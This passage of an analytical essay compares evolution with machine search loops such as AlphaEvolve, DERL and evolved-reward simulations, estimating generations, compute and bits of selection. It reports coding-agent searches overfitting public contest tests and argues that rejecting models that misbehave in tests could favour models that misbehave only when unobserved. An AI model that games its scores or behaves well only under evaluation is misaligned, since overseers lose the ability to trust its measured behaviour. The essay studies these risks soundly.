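A language model can also make many coordinated changes at once. In the matrix search, AlphaEvolve added a penalty for numbers that were not multiples of one half, a schedule that strengthened the penalty over time, and a range of penalty strengths to try. The schedule is useless without the penalty, so random mutation would have had to make several of these changes together. Real and colleagues' image classifiers got stuck at local optima because escaping them required several changes at once.

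The winning matrix program took 15 mutations, and by a rough calculation little of its content came from selection. If the search sampled 5,000 programs, identifying one of them takes 12.3 bits, so specifying all 15 programs along the winning line takes at most 184 bits, or 23 characters of plain text. The scores in the prompts added some information. But the changes run to more than a hundred lines of code, and most of that content must have come from the language model, which learned it from text that people wrote. By Hledík and colleagues' measure, the model's knowledge doesn't count as a gain from selection, because it would go into the programs even without selection.

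Generation counts are hard to compare. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of four evolutionary coding agents on mathematical problems and programming contests. Each run had 100 rounds, and the runs produced 10,672 different programs in total, or about 88 per run. The best program was typically only six steps of descent from the starting program on the mathematical problems and four on the contests, and most of the budget went into branches that died out.

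Six steps can be enough here because one step may replace a whole method, whereas six steps of random mutation would achieve almost nothing. The number of steps is also a poor measure of how much changed, since many steps only adjusted a constant. This was the most common kind of edit, but structural changes, efficiency improvements and the use of outside code libraries were more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted.

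Pelleriti and colleagues also checked whether gains made during the search carried over to the tests that decide the contest rankings. The search used the contest problems' public tests as fitness, but private tests decide the ranking. When they retested the leading programs from 30 runs on the private tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems, meaning that they had improved the public score in ways that did not carry over. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 private rating points and another lost 1,610, although the second system's public score had gone up.

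This is a failure of measurement rather than divergence in the sense that applies to humans, because a contest program has no desires. It shows that even a search with fewer than 100 candidates can exploit a flaw in its fitness score. People notice and fix such flaws, which nobody did for natural selection. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead it to valid solutions.

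### Searches that write rewards for other learners

Most of AlphaEvolve's programs contain no learner that could acquire goals. Two newer systems are closer to evolution because they search over the rewards that direct another system's behaviour.

*Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes DERL, a program that uses a small language model to write reward formulas. In each outer step, the small model writes eight formulas, and DERL uses each one to train a separate copy of a larger language model to do a task, such as putting a watch in a safe in a text-based simulated house. DERL then measures how often each copy succeeds at validation tasks. The searches ran for 5 to 16 outer steps, or 40 to 128 training runs. One outer step on the household tasks took about 7.3 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the 16 steps took about 1.2 × 10²¹, or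 13 times as many as a run of Google's 2017 search for image classifiers.

DERL's outer loop uses the formulas' scores to update the proposer's weights by reinforcement learning, making the proposer more likely to write formulas similar to the successful ones instead of copying them. On school maths problems, the average score of the trained models rose from 75.1% to 78.3% over seven outer steps. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the proposer with GPT-4o, a much larger model that saw the previous scores but was not trained on them, the average stayed between 76.2% and 77.0%.

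The formulas for the household tasks combine four measurements. One is whether the agent succeeded. The other three rate the first, middle and last third of the attempt by whether each action fits the agent's stated purpose for it. The proposer can add, subtract, multiply and divide these measurements, so it can turn a reward into a penalty, which was impossible in Capture the Flag. In one experiment, the researchers reversed the sign of a useful measurement, and the proposer learned to give it a negative weight.

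One formula that DERL found is success + (first × middle ÷ 2) − (last ÷ 3). An agent that succeeds with perfect steps throughout gets 1.17 points, while one that succeeds with perfect steps in the first two thirds and bad ones in the last gets 1.5. The formula rewards sloppy work near the end, and selection on success doesn't remove this flaw as long as the agents still succeed. In one run, agents trained with this formula succeeded at 85.9% of validation tasks when it appeared in the second outer step and 89.8% in the fourth.

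The two results for the same formula also show that the fitness measurement is noisy. Another formula appeared three times in a single step and scored 87.5%, 89.3% and 87.9%, so differences of a point or two between formulas are about as large as the variation due to chance. The outer loop mostly eliminated formulas that failed outright. In the first step, three of the eight formulas produced no successes, and by the fourth step the lowest score was 82.4%.

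Agents with evolved rewards also did better on kinds of household task they had not trained on, succeeding 65% of the time, compared with 30% for agents rewarded only for success. So a reward that differs from fitness can still increase it, even in unfamiliar situations, because it gives the learner more information. As in Capture the Flag, no test made the agents choose between success and points.

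*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, October 2026) evolves reward programs for a simulated humanoid robot that moves boxes. A language model writes the programs, which divide a task into stages, each with its own points and a condition for moving to the next. For example, a program for lifting a box onto a table rewards carrying the box and then letting go. The robot's controller has already learned a wide range of movements and does not train on these rewards. A fixed procedure converts any reward into an instruction for the controller within about a thousandth of a second.

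In each round, the language model proposes several new programs based on where the best one so far fails. CMA-ES, the method behind most evolutionary merging, then tunes the numbers in each program using 192 simulated attempts. A search had five rounds and used 9.5 million simulation steps on average, enough for about 13,600 attempts, or at most about 70 programs. Success across eight families of tasks rose from 32.2% with the language model's first program to 86.5% after the search. Human-written reward programs reached 18% even after CMA-ES tuning. Each search took about two hours on one graphics processor.

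| Search | What changes | Outer steps | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | One function | Not comparable | Millions |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs of up to hundreds of lines | 15 along the winning line for matrices | Thousands |
| Runs recorded by Pelleriti and colleagues | Programs | 4 to 6 along the typical winning line | About 88 per run |
| DERL | Reward formulas | 5 to 16 | 40 to 128 |
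| InterEvolve | Staged reward programs | 5 | At most about 70 |

InterEvolve evolves rewards but has no inner loop. Its controller's weights never change, so a reward affects the robot only while the program runs and does not give it a lasting goal. DERL has both evolved rewards and an inner loop, but its outer loop is tiny, and people chose the measurements that its formulas combine.

### Open models as a population

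People also vary and select models without a program organising the process. Hugging Face is a website where developers publish models that anyone can download, and many of those models are fine-tuned versions of others. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced these relationships among 1.86 million models.

This population is far larger than any in the previous sections except AutoML-Zero's, but its family trees are shallow. The study counts 191,072 links between a model and a fine-tuned child, 40,922 chains of three models and 10,965 chains of four. Only about one model in ten has a recorded parent from which it was fine-tuned, and about one in 170 has a recorded great-grandparent. One family, descended from an IBM language model, had 147 members over five generations. The IBM model had 18 children, only two of which had children of their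 own.

A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, so it inherits nearly everything its parent learned. Laufer and colleagues compared the labels and descriptions that developers publish with their models, such as the licence, the languages and the type of task, rather than the weights. Related models resembled each other more than random pairs did, but siblings were more alike than parents and children. If changes were random, siblings would be less alike than parents and children, because each sibling would have changed in its own way. Developers tend to make the same changes. They drop languages until only English remains, shorten the documentation and replace restrictive licences with permissive ones, sometimes against the terms of the original licence.

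About 15% of children had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different type of task. These rates are extremely high by biological standards, but they partly reflect the information developers entered in a form.

In one respect, this population is more like a natural one than the others are, because nobody chose its fitness score. A model leaves descendants if developers choose to build on it, which they may do for its abilities, size or licence. An unwanted disposition could spread with it unnoticed, as some did when researchers merged models. But selection has had little time to act, because there have been only a few generations, and most new models descend directly from one that a company trained.

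### Company research as an outer loop

Byrnes compares the engineers who write the training code to evolution, which makes each AI company's research an outer loop. A company trains a model, measures it, keeps what worked and changes the recipe for the next one. The heritable material is the code, the data, the researchers' knowledge and sometimes a set of weights.

This loop has few generations. OpenAI's numbered models went from GPT-1 in 2018 to GPT-6 in 2026, which is five steps in eight years. Most of the evaluations come from the many smaller experiments that researchers run between these steps.

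AI systems can do some of this research themselves, as AlphaEvolve did when it sped up the training of the language model it runs on. This could greatly increase the number of evaluations. If a company had 30,000 AI agents that each ran one small experiment a day, they would run about 11 million a year. The low estimate for the human lineage since its split from chimpanzees is 25 billion lives, over 2,000 times as many.

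An experiment can give researchers much more information than one life contributes to natural selection. Selection depends only on how many descendants a person leaves, while researchers can read a model's answers, work out what went wrong and change the part of the recipe that caused it. They can also test a model's behavior separately from its ability and withhold the model if it behaves badly.

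This is a more direct check on goals than evolution had, but it still relies on behaviour. The maze agent that heads for red things would pass every test with red doors. If a company kept rejecting models that misbehave in tests and changed nothing else, it could end up favouring models that misbehave only elsewhere. Shelving a release also leaves the training recipe unchanged, so the next model may have the same problem unless researchers find and correct the cause.

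## Simulated worlds in which rewards evolve

Researchers evolved rewards for the Capture the Flag agents, and had language models write reward programs, mainly to get agents that perform well. Others have used much smaller simulations to study where rewards come from. In these simulations, creatures look for food on a grid or a flat plane. Selection acts on how much they eat or how many offspring they leave, but the reward each creature learns from can be something else.

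### A penalty for thirst

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, put an agent on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always has food and another always has water, in locations that vary between simulated worlds but stay fixed throughout an agent's life. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one time step. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning at each step. A thirsty agent cannot eat. Fitness is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry, so drinking does not directly increase it.

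The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each situation, with later rewards counting for less. After each action, it moves the estimate for that action a little towards the reward it received plus the best estimate for the new situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random.

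A reward function in this world is a list of four numbers between −1 and 1, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 lists by letting agents live for 75,000 steps with each one and comparing the average fitness. This exhaustive search has no population or generations, but it selects rewards by the fitness of the learners that use them, which is the part of evolution the researchers wanted to study.

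The best list was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more per step if it is also thirsty, and this penalty leads it to seek water. Every list of rewards that beat the best list that ignored thirst included some penalty of this kind. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04 and fell quickly on either side. Some lists kept agents free of thirst far more of the time, but they made drinking so rewarding that the agents ate too little.

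The negative rewards for hunger also help by encouraging the agent to explore. The table's estimates start close to zero, so an action that leaves the agent hungry soon looks worse than one it has not tried. A positive reward for eating and zero for hunger is the most literal translation of fitness into reward, but it does not encourage exploration in this way, and it did very badly.

### Boxes that hold food

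In another world on the same grid, the food is in two boxes in two of the four corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens a box, it has one step to eat before the food escapes. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Fitness is the number of meals.

Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions here and averaged the results over 200 sampled worlds. In one version, closed boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In another, a life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account from 2010, list the best rewards:

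| Situation | Food throughout | Food in second half only | Best reward for eating alone, food throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, opening one box while the other is open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, opening one box while the other is closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.005 |
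| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.005 |

Both of the best functions reward a hungry agent more for opening a box than for any other outcome that leaves it hungry, although opening a box adds to fitness only if the agent then eats. Agents with these functions learned to run back and forth between the boxes, which yields more food than waiting at one. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly stayed near one box until it closed and then opened it again. As with thirst, the search could overshoot, and some reward functions produced agents that opened boxes constantly and didn't stop to eat.

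When food appeared only after step 10,000, the best agents spent the steps before that opening empty boxes. This seemed pointless at the time, but it taught them how to reach and open the boxes, so they ate at nearly their full rate as soon as food appeared. Agents rewarded only for eating had to learn these skills after step 10,000.

### Why a reward for fitness is not enough

Singh and colleagues define the optimal reward function as the one that gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it, averaged over the worlds the agent might be born into. The candidates include a reward for fitness itself, so the optimal function can never do worse than that one. They found that it did much better, because of the learner's limits.

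An agent's lifespan limits how much it can learn. In a world that doesn't change, Q-learning eventually finds the behaviour that earns the most reward, provided that it gets enough experience and keeps adjusting its estimates in the right way. Given enough time, an agent rewarded only for eating would therefore learn to eat as much as possible, without needing a reward for opening boxes. But lives in the boxes world are generally too short for this, and fitness counts the whole life, including the time spent learning.

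This also explains why a temporary reward would not be enough. Engineers often add shaping rewards, which speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, but their influence fades as the agent learns. In the world where food comes late, a shaping reward for opening boxes could fade before the food arrives, while an evolved taste for opening them lasts for life.

Singh and colleagues tested the other limit, the learner's ability, in a third world. A bird lives on a grid of three short corridors, and a worm sits at the end of one of them. The bird sees the worm only when it is on the same square. When the bird eats the worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird plans its actions with a model of the world that it builds from experience, but the model assumes that what the bird sees now is all that matters, so it cannot represent that a corridor the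 bird has just checked is empty.

The reward in this world has two parts. One is 1 if the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise. The other is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation, so it is high for things the bird has not done recently. The search varied the weight of each part. Over lives of 10,000 steps and 200 sampled worlds, the results were:

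| Reward | Weight of eating | Weight of novelty | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A simulated bird rewarded only for eating worms does far worse than one that gets no reward at all. It gets stuck because its faulty model predicts worms where it has found them before. A longer life would not fix this, because the error is built into the way the bird learns. The best reward gives novelty almost seven times the weight of eating, and with it the bird searches the corridors systematically for its whole life.

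### Birth and death without a selector

In these experiments, people chose the fitness score that a program used to compare reward functions. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2024) removes this central comparison. Its agents are discs that push themselves around a walled plane and eat by touching food. Eating adds energy, while moving and staying alive use it up. The chance of dying at each step rises with age and as energy runs low, and the chance of having a child rises with energy. Each child has one parent, appears near it and takes 40% of the parent's energy.

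Each agent inherits two numbers, a weight for food and a weight for movement, and its reward at each step is

reward = (food weight × items eaten) + (0.01 × movement weight × size of the motor output).

A child inherits its parent's reward weights with random changes, mostly small but occasionally large, within a range of −10 to 10. Each agent's brain is a small neural network that starts with random weights at birth and learns by reinforcement throughout life. Unlike in population-based training, agents don't pass on anything they learn to their children.

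Each run began with 50 agents whose weights were close to zero. The population then stayed at about 130 to 150 for some ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations, which took 10 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. That is roughly 40,000 to 60,000 lives per run, or more if many agents died before they reproduced. The researchers had to tune the conditions to keep the population alive. When they doubled the energy cost of movement, the population died out within about a million steps in all ten test runs.

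The rewards that evolved depended on the food supply:

| World | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, food scattered evenly | Positive in nearly all agents, mostly above 4 | Clearly positive in two runs, slightly negative in three |
| Larger, so food is sparser | Positive | Positive or negative, somewhat lower than the baseline |
| Smaller, so food is denser | Slightly positive, rarely large | No clear tendency |
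| Food concentrated in the centre | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Food in one area that moves from corner to corner | Similar to the baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

When food was easy to get, agents survived regardless of what they found rewarding, so selection on their rewards was weak. Scarcity led them to evolve a strong reward for food. Kanagawa and Doya expected the reward weights for movement to become negative, acting like fatigue to save energy, and were surprised to find positive ones. They suggest that a reward for movement helps newborn agents, which must start exploring before they have found any food, although it may make experienced agents waste energy.

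The formula allows a reward that is only loosely tied to survival. Suppose an agent has a movement weight of 1 and a motor output of 50, which is within the allowed range. It collects 0.5 points at every step, which over the several hundred steps between meals adds up to far more than the 4 to 10 points for a meal. Most of this agent's reward comes from moving. It survives because it can move towards food without losing any of that reward.

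The researchers also added other kinds of food. Agents evolved reward weights ranging from negative to positive for food with only a fifth of the normal energy, even though eating it always helps a little. The researchers suspect that a negative weight can keep agents looking for better food. When they added poisonous food, which removes energy, agents in most runs evolved a positive weight for it. These agents survived because their weight for normal food was higher.

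Drift may explain part of this. In a population of 140 agents that each carry one copy of their weights, drift outweighs selection on effects on reproduction much smaller than one in 140, or 0.7%. Liking poison may reduce an agent's reproduction by less than that if the agent rarely meets it. But drift does not favour positive weights over negative ones, and a handful of runs is too few to tell whether the bias towards liking poison is real. The weight for normal food was stable in both experiments, presumably because agents that do not want normal food starve.

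*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) uses the same design with predators and prey. Agents also inherit weights on what they sense, so an agent can be born with a reward or penalty for being near another animal.

### Inherited judgement and inborn behaviour

Kanagawa and Doya's agents inherit their rewards and have to learn all their behaviour, whereas real animals inherit some of both. Ackley and Littman had studied inherited rewards and behaviour together much earlier, in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), to find out whether learning could work with natural selection as its only feedback. They simulated a world with adaptive and non-adaptive organisms and found that evolution and learning together were better than either alone at producing populations that survived to the end of the simulation.

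Singh and colleagues note that their own agents inherit rewards for events such as eating and have to learn which situations lead to those events, whereas Ackley and Littman evolved the judgement of situations directly. A creature in Ackley and Littman's work could be born with a sense that one place is better than another.

Ackley and Littman then ran one well-adapted population far past the original time limit, and it eventually died out. They attributed its long survival to the Baldwin effect, in which learning guides evolution. Animals whose inborn behaviour is nearly right survive by learning the rest. Selection then favours descendants that have less to learn, so what the ancestors learned gradually becomes inborn. They attributed the extinction to an effect they called shielding.

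In principle, the Baldwin effect can undermine inherited goals. Suppose animals inherit a dislike of predators and therefore learn to avoid them. Once their descendants avoid predators from birth, an animal without the dislike survives about as well as one with it. Selection then stops removing mutations that weaken or even reverse the dislike, so the goal can drift while the behaviour remains good. This becomes dangerous if animals with a faulty goal later learn to abandon the inborn behaviour that had been protecting them.

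Batali and Grundy (1996), in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, start from the premise that learning can improve an animal's chances of reproducing only if the animal has an innate way to detect whether its actions help or harm those chances, as pain does for most injuries. They argue that this motivation system has to evolve along with the behaviours it evaluates.

### Why not want only offspring?

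The simulations suggest that selection favours intermediate wants because learners have short lives and limited abilities. Economists have reached a similar conclusion about why people care about food. Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best if it wanted only descendants. It would eat because it knew that starving would prevent it from having children.

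*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) models the answer mathematically. The number of offspring depends on an action x and on the state of the world σ, which nobody observes exactly. Two sources give partial information about σ. The history of the lineage, s, covers what has stayed true for many generations, such as fatty food being a good source of energy. The other source, t, is what the individual can see, such as where the prey is today. The individual does not know s, but selection can build s into its utility function, the measure of what it wants. The individual then chooses the action with the highest expected utility, given t.

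If the individual knew both s and t, wanting only offspring would be ideal. If its utility could depend on every detail of t, selection could make it an automaton that wants the right action in every circumstance. Rayo and Robson consider both unrealistic. They prove that when the individual knows only t, and its utility cannot depend on t, wanting only offspring is almost never optimal. Under some conditions on how actions and states combine, the best choice does result from a utility of the form

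U = y + α(x, s),

where y is the number of offspring and α is a taste for certain actions, which the lineage's information determines.

In their simplest example, fitness falls with the square of the distance between the action and its ideal value, so y = −(x − σ)². Suppose x is the number of hours a forager spends gathering food each day. The lineage's history indicates six hours, and today's signs indicate two. If the lineage's information is three times as precise, the best estimate gives it a weight λ of 0.75 and today's signs a weight of 0.25, which comes to 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 2, or five hours. A forager who wants only offspring and sees only today's signs gathers for two hours. The model corrects this by adding a dislike of departing from six hours:

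U = y − (λ / (1 − λ)) × (x − 6)².

With λ at 0.75, the dislike has a weight of three. The forager minimizes the squared distance from two hours plus three times the squared distance from six, so the best compromise is five hours, and it doesn't need to know why it wants to keep gathering.

As the lineage's information becomes more precise, λ approaches 1 and the taste overwhelms the desire for offspring. If the information is worthless, λ is zero and only the desire for offspring remains. Rayo and Robson illustrate the difference with a hike across Baffin Island. Hikers worry more about polar bears than about rivers, though rivers are more dangerous overall because there are so many to cross. Hikers seldom have a good reason to approach a large animal with fangs, so an inborn fear serves them well, but they often have good reasons to cross a river, so that decision is better left to the hiker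 on the spot.

In this theory, evolved wants differ from fitness but still lead to the behaviour that best serves fitness given all the available information, at least in the world that shaped them. Rayo and Robson note that this may no longer hold because of contraception and other modern changes. They also assume that selection has already found the best utility function, and do not model the trial and error that leads to it. Kanagawa and Doya's agents evolved through that trial and error in a small population, and many developed a taste for poison, which the theory would not predict.

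### Changing the world afterwards

Neither Singh and colleagues nor Kanagawa and Doya put agents with evolved rewards in a world where those rewards no longer improved fitness. When they changed the conditions, they searched or evolved again from the start. Ackley and Littman tested their population by running it for longer. *Habitats* (2026) evolves whole reward programs but keeps the rules of its environment fixed. The published rewards still allow some predictions about what would happen if agents with evolved rewards were moved to such a world.

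If thirst no longer stopped the agent in the first grid world from eating, the agent could stay beside the food for life, and going to the water would waste time. With the evolved reward, it would probably still learn to stay and eat, because it would receive 1.0 for being fed while thirsty, and a drink would raise its reward by only 0.04 per step.

This would be partly luck, because the reward for being fed and thirsty had little effect on fitness in the original world. A thirsty agent cannot eat there, so it is in that state only when thirst returns immediately after a meal, about one time in ten. A search could have settled on −1 almost as easily as on 1.0, and an agent with a reward of −1 would not eat while thirsty in the new world, even though it could.

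The bird would do much worse if worms always reappeared on the same square, where it could stand and eat at every step. Doing so would earn it 0.147 per step, because repeating an action makes the novelty part zero. An action it had not taken for ten steps would earn it 0.989 × 0.9, or about 0.89, so it would keep exploring and leave most of the worms uneaten. A bird rewarded only for eating, which caught one worm in a lifetime in the original world, would stay on the right square once it found it and eat thousands.

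Experience would not teach the bird to stop exploring, because what it finds rewarding is fixed for life and exploring does bring it more reward. Only further selection in the new world could change that.

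## The numbers side by side

The table below puts the biological cases next to the machine searches. "Est." marks a figure that rests on a rough assumption.

| Case | Population | Generations or rounds | Evaluations | Compute | Heritable material |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lineage since the split from chimpanzees | 10,000 effective, up to 10 million heads | 250,000 | 25 billion to 2.5 trillion lives (est.) | At most 2 × 10³⁶ operations (est.) | Genome, up to 6 billion bits |
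| All animals with nervous systems | 10²¹ | Unknown | Unknown | 10⁴¹ operations (est.) | Genomes |
| Lenski's bacteria, 12 flasks | 5 to 500 million per flask | 73,500 | Over 60 trillion cells | None comparable | Genome, up to about 10 million bits |
| Tame foxes | 130 parents | 30 | 33,000 (est.) | None comparable | Genome |
| Population-based training, translation | 32 | 200 rounds | 6,400 | 12.8 million gradient steps | 4 settings, weights |
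| Population-based training, images | 45 | 200 rounds | 9,000 | 45 million gradient steps | 2 learning rates, weights |
| Capture the Flag | 30 | At most 450 rounds | At most 13,500, from 13.5 million games | Over 120 years of play | 13 reward values, 8 settings, weights |
| Evolved altruism (Cleanup, Harvest) | 50 policies | At most 37 rounds | At most 1,850 | 150 million steps | 14 reward numbers, weights |
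| Google's image classifiers, 2017 | 1,000 | 24 replacements (est.) | 24,000 (est.) | 9 × 10¹⁹ operations | Architecture, learning rate, weights |
| AmoebaNet | 100 | 44 generations (est.), 200 replacements | 20,000 | 76,000 processor-hours | 98 bits |
| AutoML-Zero | 1 million | 10 million replacements (est.) | 10¹³ (est.) | 1.2 million core-hours | A short program |
| Sakana's weight merge | 9 | 111 | 1,000 | Half a billion tokens (est.) | 6 numbers |
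| AlphaEvolve, matrix search | Not reported | 15 along the winning line | Thousands | Up to about 100 compute-hours each | A program |
| Typical coding-agent run, 2026 | Grows to about 88 | 4 to 6 along the winning line | About 88 | 134 model calls, 2.2 million tokens | A program |
| DERL | 8 per step | 16 | 128 | 1.2 × 10²¹ operations | Weights of the model that writes rewards |
| Simulated foragers (Kanagawa and Doya) | 130 to 150 | 300 to 400 | 40,000 to 60,000 lives | 10 to 12 processor-hours | 2 reward weights |
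| Reward search in the boxes world | None | One exhaustive pass | 54,000 reward functions, 200 worlds each | 10¹¹ steps | 7 reward values |

The fox figure assumes that the 30 males were 5% of the young males and the 100 vixens were 20% of the young females, which makes about 1,100 young foxes per generation. Pelleriti and colleagues report how many model calls and tokens the coding agents used.

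### The raw ratios

AmoebaNet's search covered 20,000 networks, while the human lineage had 2.5 billion effective lives (10,000 individuals in each of 250,000 generations), or 125,000 times as many. Counting actual rather than effective individuals raises the ratio to between about one million and 125 million. The ratio of generations is smaller, about 5,700 to one.

The gap in compute looks far larger. Cotra's evolution anchor of 10⁴¹ operations is about 10²¹ times what Google's 2017 search used. For the human lineage alone, the ratio is at most 2 × 10¹⁶, because the lineage had up to 100 million times as many evaluations and each one took about 200 million times as much compute. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, a brain performs about 8 × 10²³ operations in 25 years, while an average network in the 2017 search took about 4 × 10¹⁵.

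AI developers have largely closed the gap in compute per learner, but not in the number of learners. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations, within a factor of ten of one human brain's activity over a generation. AutoML-Zero is the only machine search in the table with more evaluations than the human lineage, and each of its candidates ran for a fraction of a millisecond.

Evaluation counts for the newest searches can also be misleading because one evaluation may contain a whole search. In the mode that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* mostly uses, each program AlphaEvolve tests is a search procedure that may try a great many constructions before its time runs out. Similarly, an agent in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) may run up to ten analyses of its own for each program it submits.

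### How much selection happens in each round

These ratios treat all evaluations as equal, but a population changes only to the extent that its members reproduce unequally. Hledík and colleagues measure this inequality with their quantity C:

C = the sum over all candidates of p′ × log₂(p′ / p)

Here p is a candidate's share of the population before selection and p′ its share afterwards. *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013) uses the same sum to measure the information that separates two populations, then adds the sum with p and p′ swapped. That two-way total becomes infinite when selection removes a candidate, as machine searches routinely do, so the one-way sum is the useful one here.

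In the image-generation experiment by Jaderberg and colleagues, the population had 45 networks, and in each round copies of the top nine could replace the bottom nine. The calculation for a full round is:

- Each of the top nine goes from a share of 1/45 to 2/45. It contributes 2/45 × log₂(2), and the nine together contribute 0.4 bits.
- The middle 27 keep their shares and contribute nothing, because log₂(1) is zero.
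- The bottom nine disappear and contribute nothing, because p′ is zero.

So one round applies 0.4 bits of selection, and 200 rounds apply at most 80 bits. By coincidence, the inherited schedule of learning rates can also hold about 80 bits. A fifth of the networks in each round are new copies, so a line of descent includes about 40 copying steps in 200 rounds. Each step doubles or halves each of the two learning rates, giving four possible outcomes, or two bits.

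In practice, the search probably put much less than 80 bits into the schedule. Selection favours networks that rank highly because of their weights or luck, whatever their learning rates. The measure also gives 0.4 bits when the scores are pure noise, since selection still duplicates nine networks and removes nine.

The copying rule that Borghi and colleagues analyse behaves differently because it copies networks in proportion to e^F, where F is fitness. If the population's fitness follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, C is 0.72 × σ² bits. A standard deviation of one point gives 0.72 bits, but a tenth of a point gives only 0.007, so selection under this rule nearly stops when the networks have similar fitness.

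AmoebaNet's selection was much harsher. For each new network, the program sampled 25 of the 100 and copied the best. The top network in the population had a 22% chance of becoming the parent instead of 1%, and the second best had a 17% chance. Choosing the best of S candidates from a large population gives

C = log₂(S) − (S − 1) / (S × ln 2),

which is 3.3 bits when S is 25. Thirty-one births therefore apply more selection than the 98 bits an AmoebaNet genome can hold, and a few hundred births apply ten times that. The count along a single line of descent is a fairer comparison with the human lineage. A line had about 44 generations in the seven days, which makes 143 bits, still more than the genome's capacity.

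The same formula gives 0.28 bits for choosing the better of two. That is the upper limit for a round of pairwise comparisons in Capture the Flag, and the real figure was lower because an agent copied another only when the other was clearly better. For Sakana's weight merge, the usual CMA-ES weights give about 1.5 bits per generation of nine candidates.

| Case | Selection per step, in bits | Steps | Total along a line |
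|---|---|---|---|
| Human lineage, if only the better half breeds | 1 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Human lineage, value used by Hledík and colleagues | 0.03 | 250,000 | 7,500 |
| Tame foxes | 3.3 | 30 | 100 |
| Population-based training, images | 0.4 | 200 | 80 |
| Capture the Flag | At most 0.28 | At most 450 | At most 125 |
| AmoebaNet | 3.3 | 44 | 143 |
| Sakana's weight merge | 1.5 | 111 | 163 |

By this measure, the machine searches are much closer to the fox experiment than to human evolution. They apply between 80 and about 160 bits of selection, and the fox breeders applied 100.

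### What the estimate assumes

The figure of one bit per generation for the human lineage comes from Kimura's argument. *Surely the cumulative power of natural selection is beyond human intelligence?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, repeats it as a rough order of magnitude for mammals. At that rate, the human lineage gained 250,000 bits, about 3,100 times the 80 bits of the image-generation experiment and 2,600 times the capacity of an AmoebaNet genome. These ratios are much smaller than the raw ratios.

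But one bit is not a safe upper limit when organisms reproduce sexually. In an addendum to *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky reports that his simulation of a sexual population did not match the limit he had described. Wei Dai, who rewrote the program, found that the information a population could maintain scaled with the inverse square of the mutation rate. The theory of Hledík and colleagues gives the same relationship when selection is weak and mutations are common in the population.

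Their limit for a population of size N is N × C bits per generation (2N × C with sex), which also changes how to read the table's last column. If selection was weak and spread over many parts of the genome, 7,500 bits of selection could have added as many as 150 million bits to the human genome. Under the same theorem, 45 networks could gain up to 18 bits per round, or 3,600 bits in 200 rounds. They almost certainly did not gain that much, because strong selection on whole networks adds closer to one bit per bit of selection. So 80 bits is a reasonable but unproven estimate of the ceiling.

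The estimate also assumes that the score reflects what the search is trying to improve. In the AmoebaNet experiments, Real and colleagues observed training noise with a standard deviation of about one percentage point of accuracy. If the true differences among designs in a population had a standard deviation of half a point, they would account for only a fifth of the variance in scores. The best of 25 would be about 2.2 points above average by its score but only 0.44 points above average in quality. Selection would still apply 3.3 bits per birth, but only about 0.6 would concern the quality of the design. Over 44 generations, the total would be about 25 bits instead of 143.

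Two of the searches provide an independent check:

- **AmoebaNet:** Evolution found better designs than 20,000 random draws did. A design that beats the best of 20,000 random ones is probably rarer than one in 20,000, and picking it out takes at least 14 bits. The true figure for AmoebaNet is therefore likely to lie between 14 and 98 bits, and 25 is plausible.
- **AutoML-Zero:** Accurate programs could be as rare as one in 10¹², so finding one takes about 40 bits. The search needed about 10¹³ evaluations to do this. It has by far the most evaluations of any machine search in the table, but its selection achieved about as much as that of searches with a few thousand.

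### Where the machine loops are stronger

Breeding only from the best, as AmoebaNet's search did, applies about 110 times as much selection per step as Hledík and colleagues assume for humans. A slow-breeding mammal species could not survive this for long. Each pair needs more than two offspring on average just to replace itself and make up for early deaths, so selection can remove few others. A program can discard 80% of its candidates and lose only the compute it spent on them.

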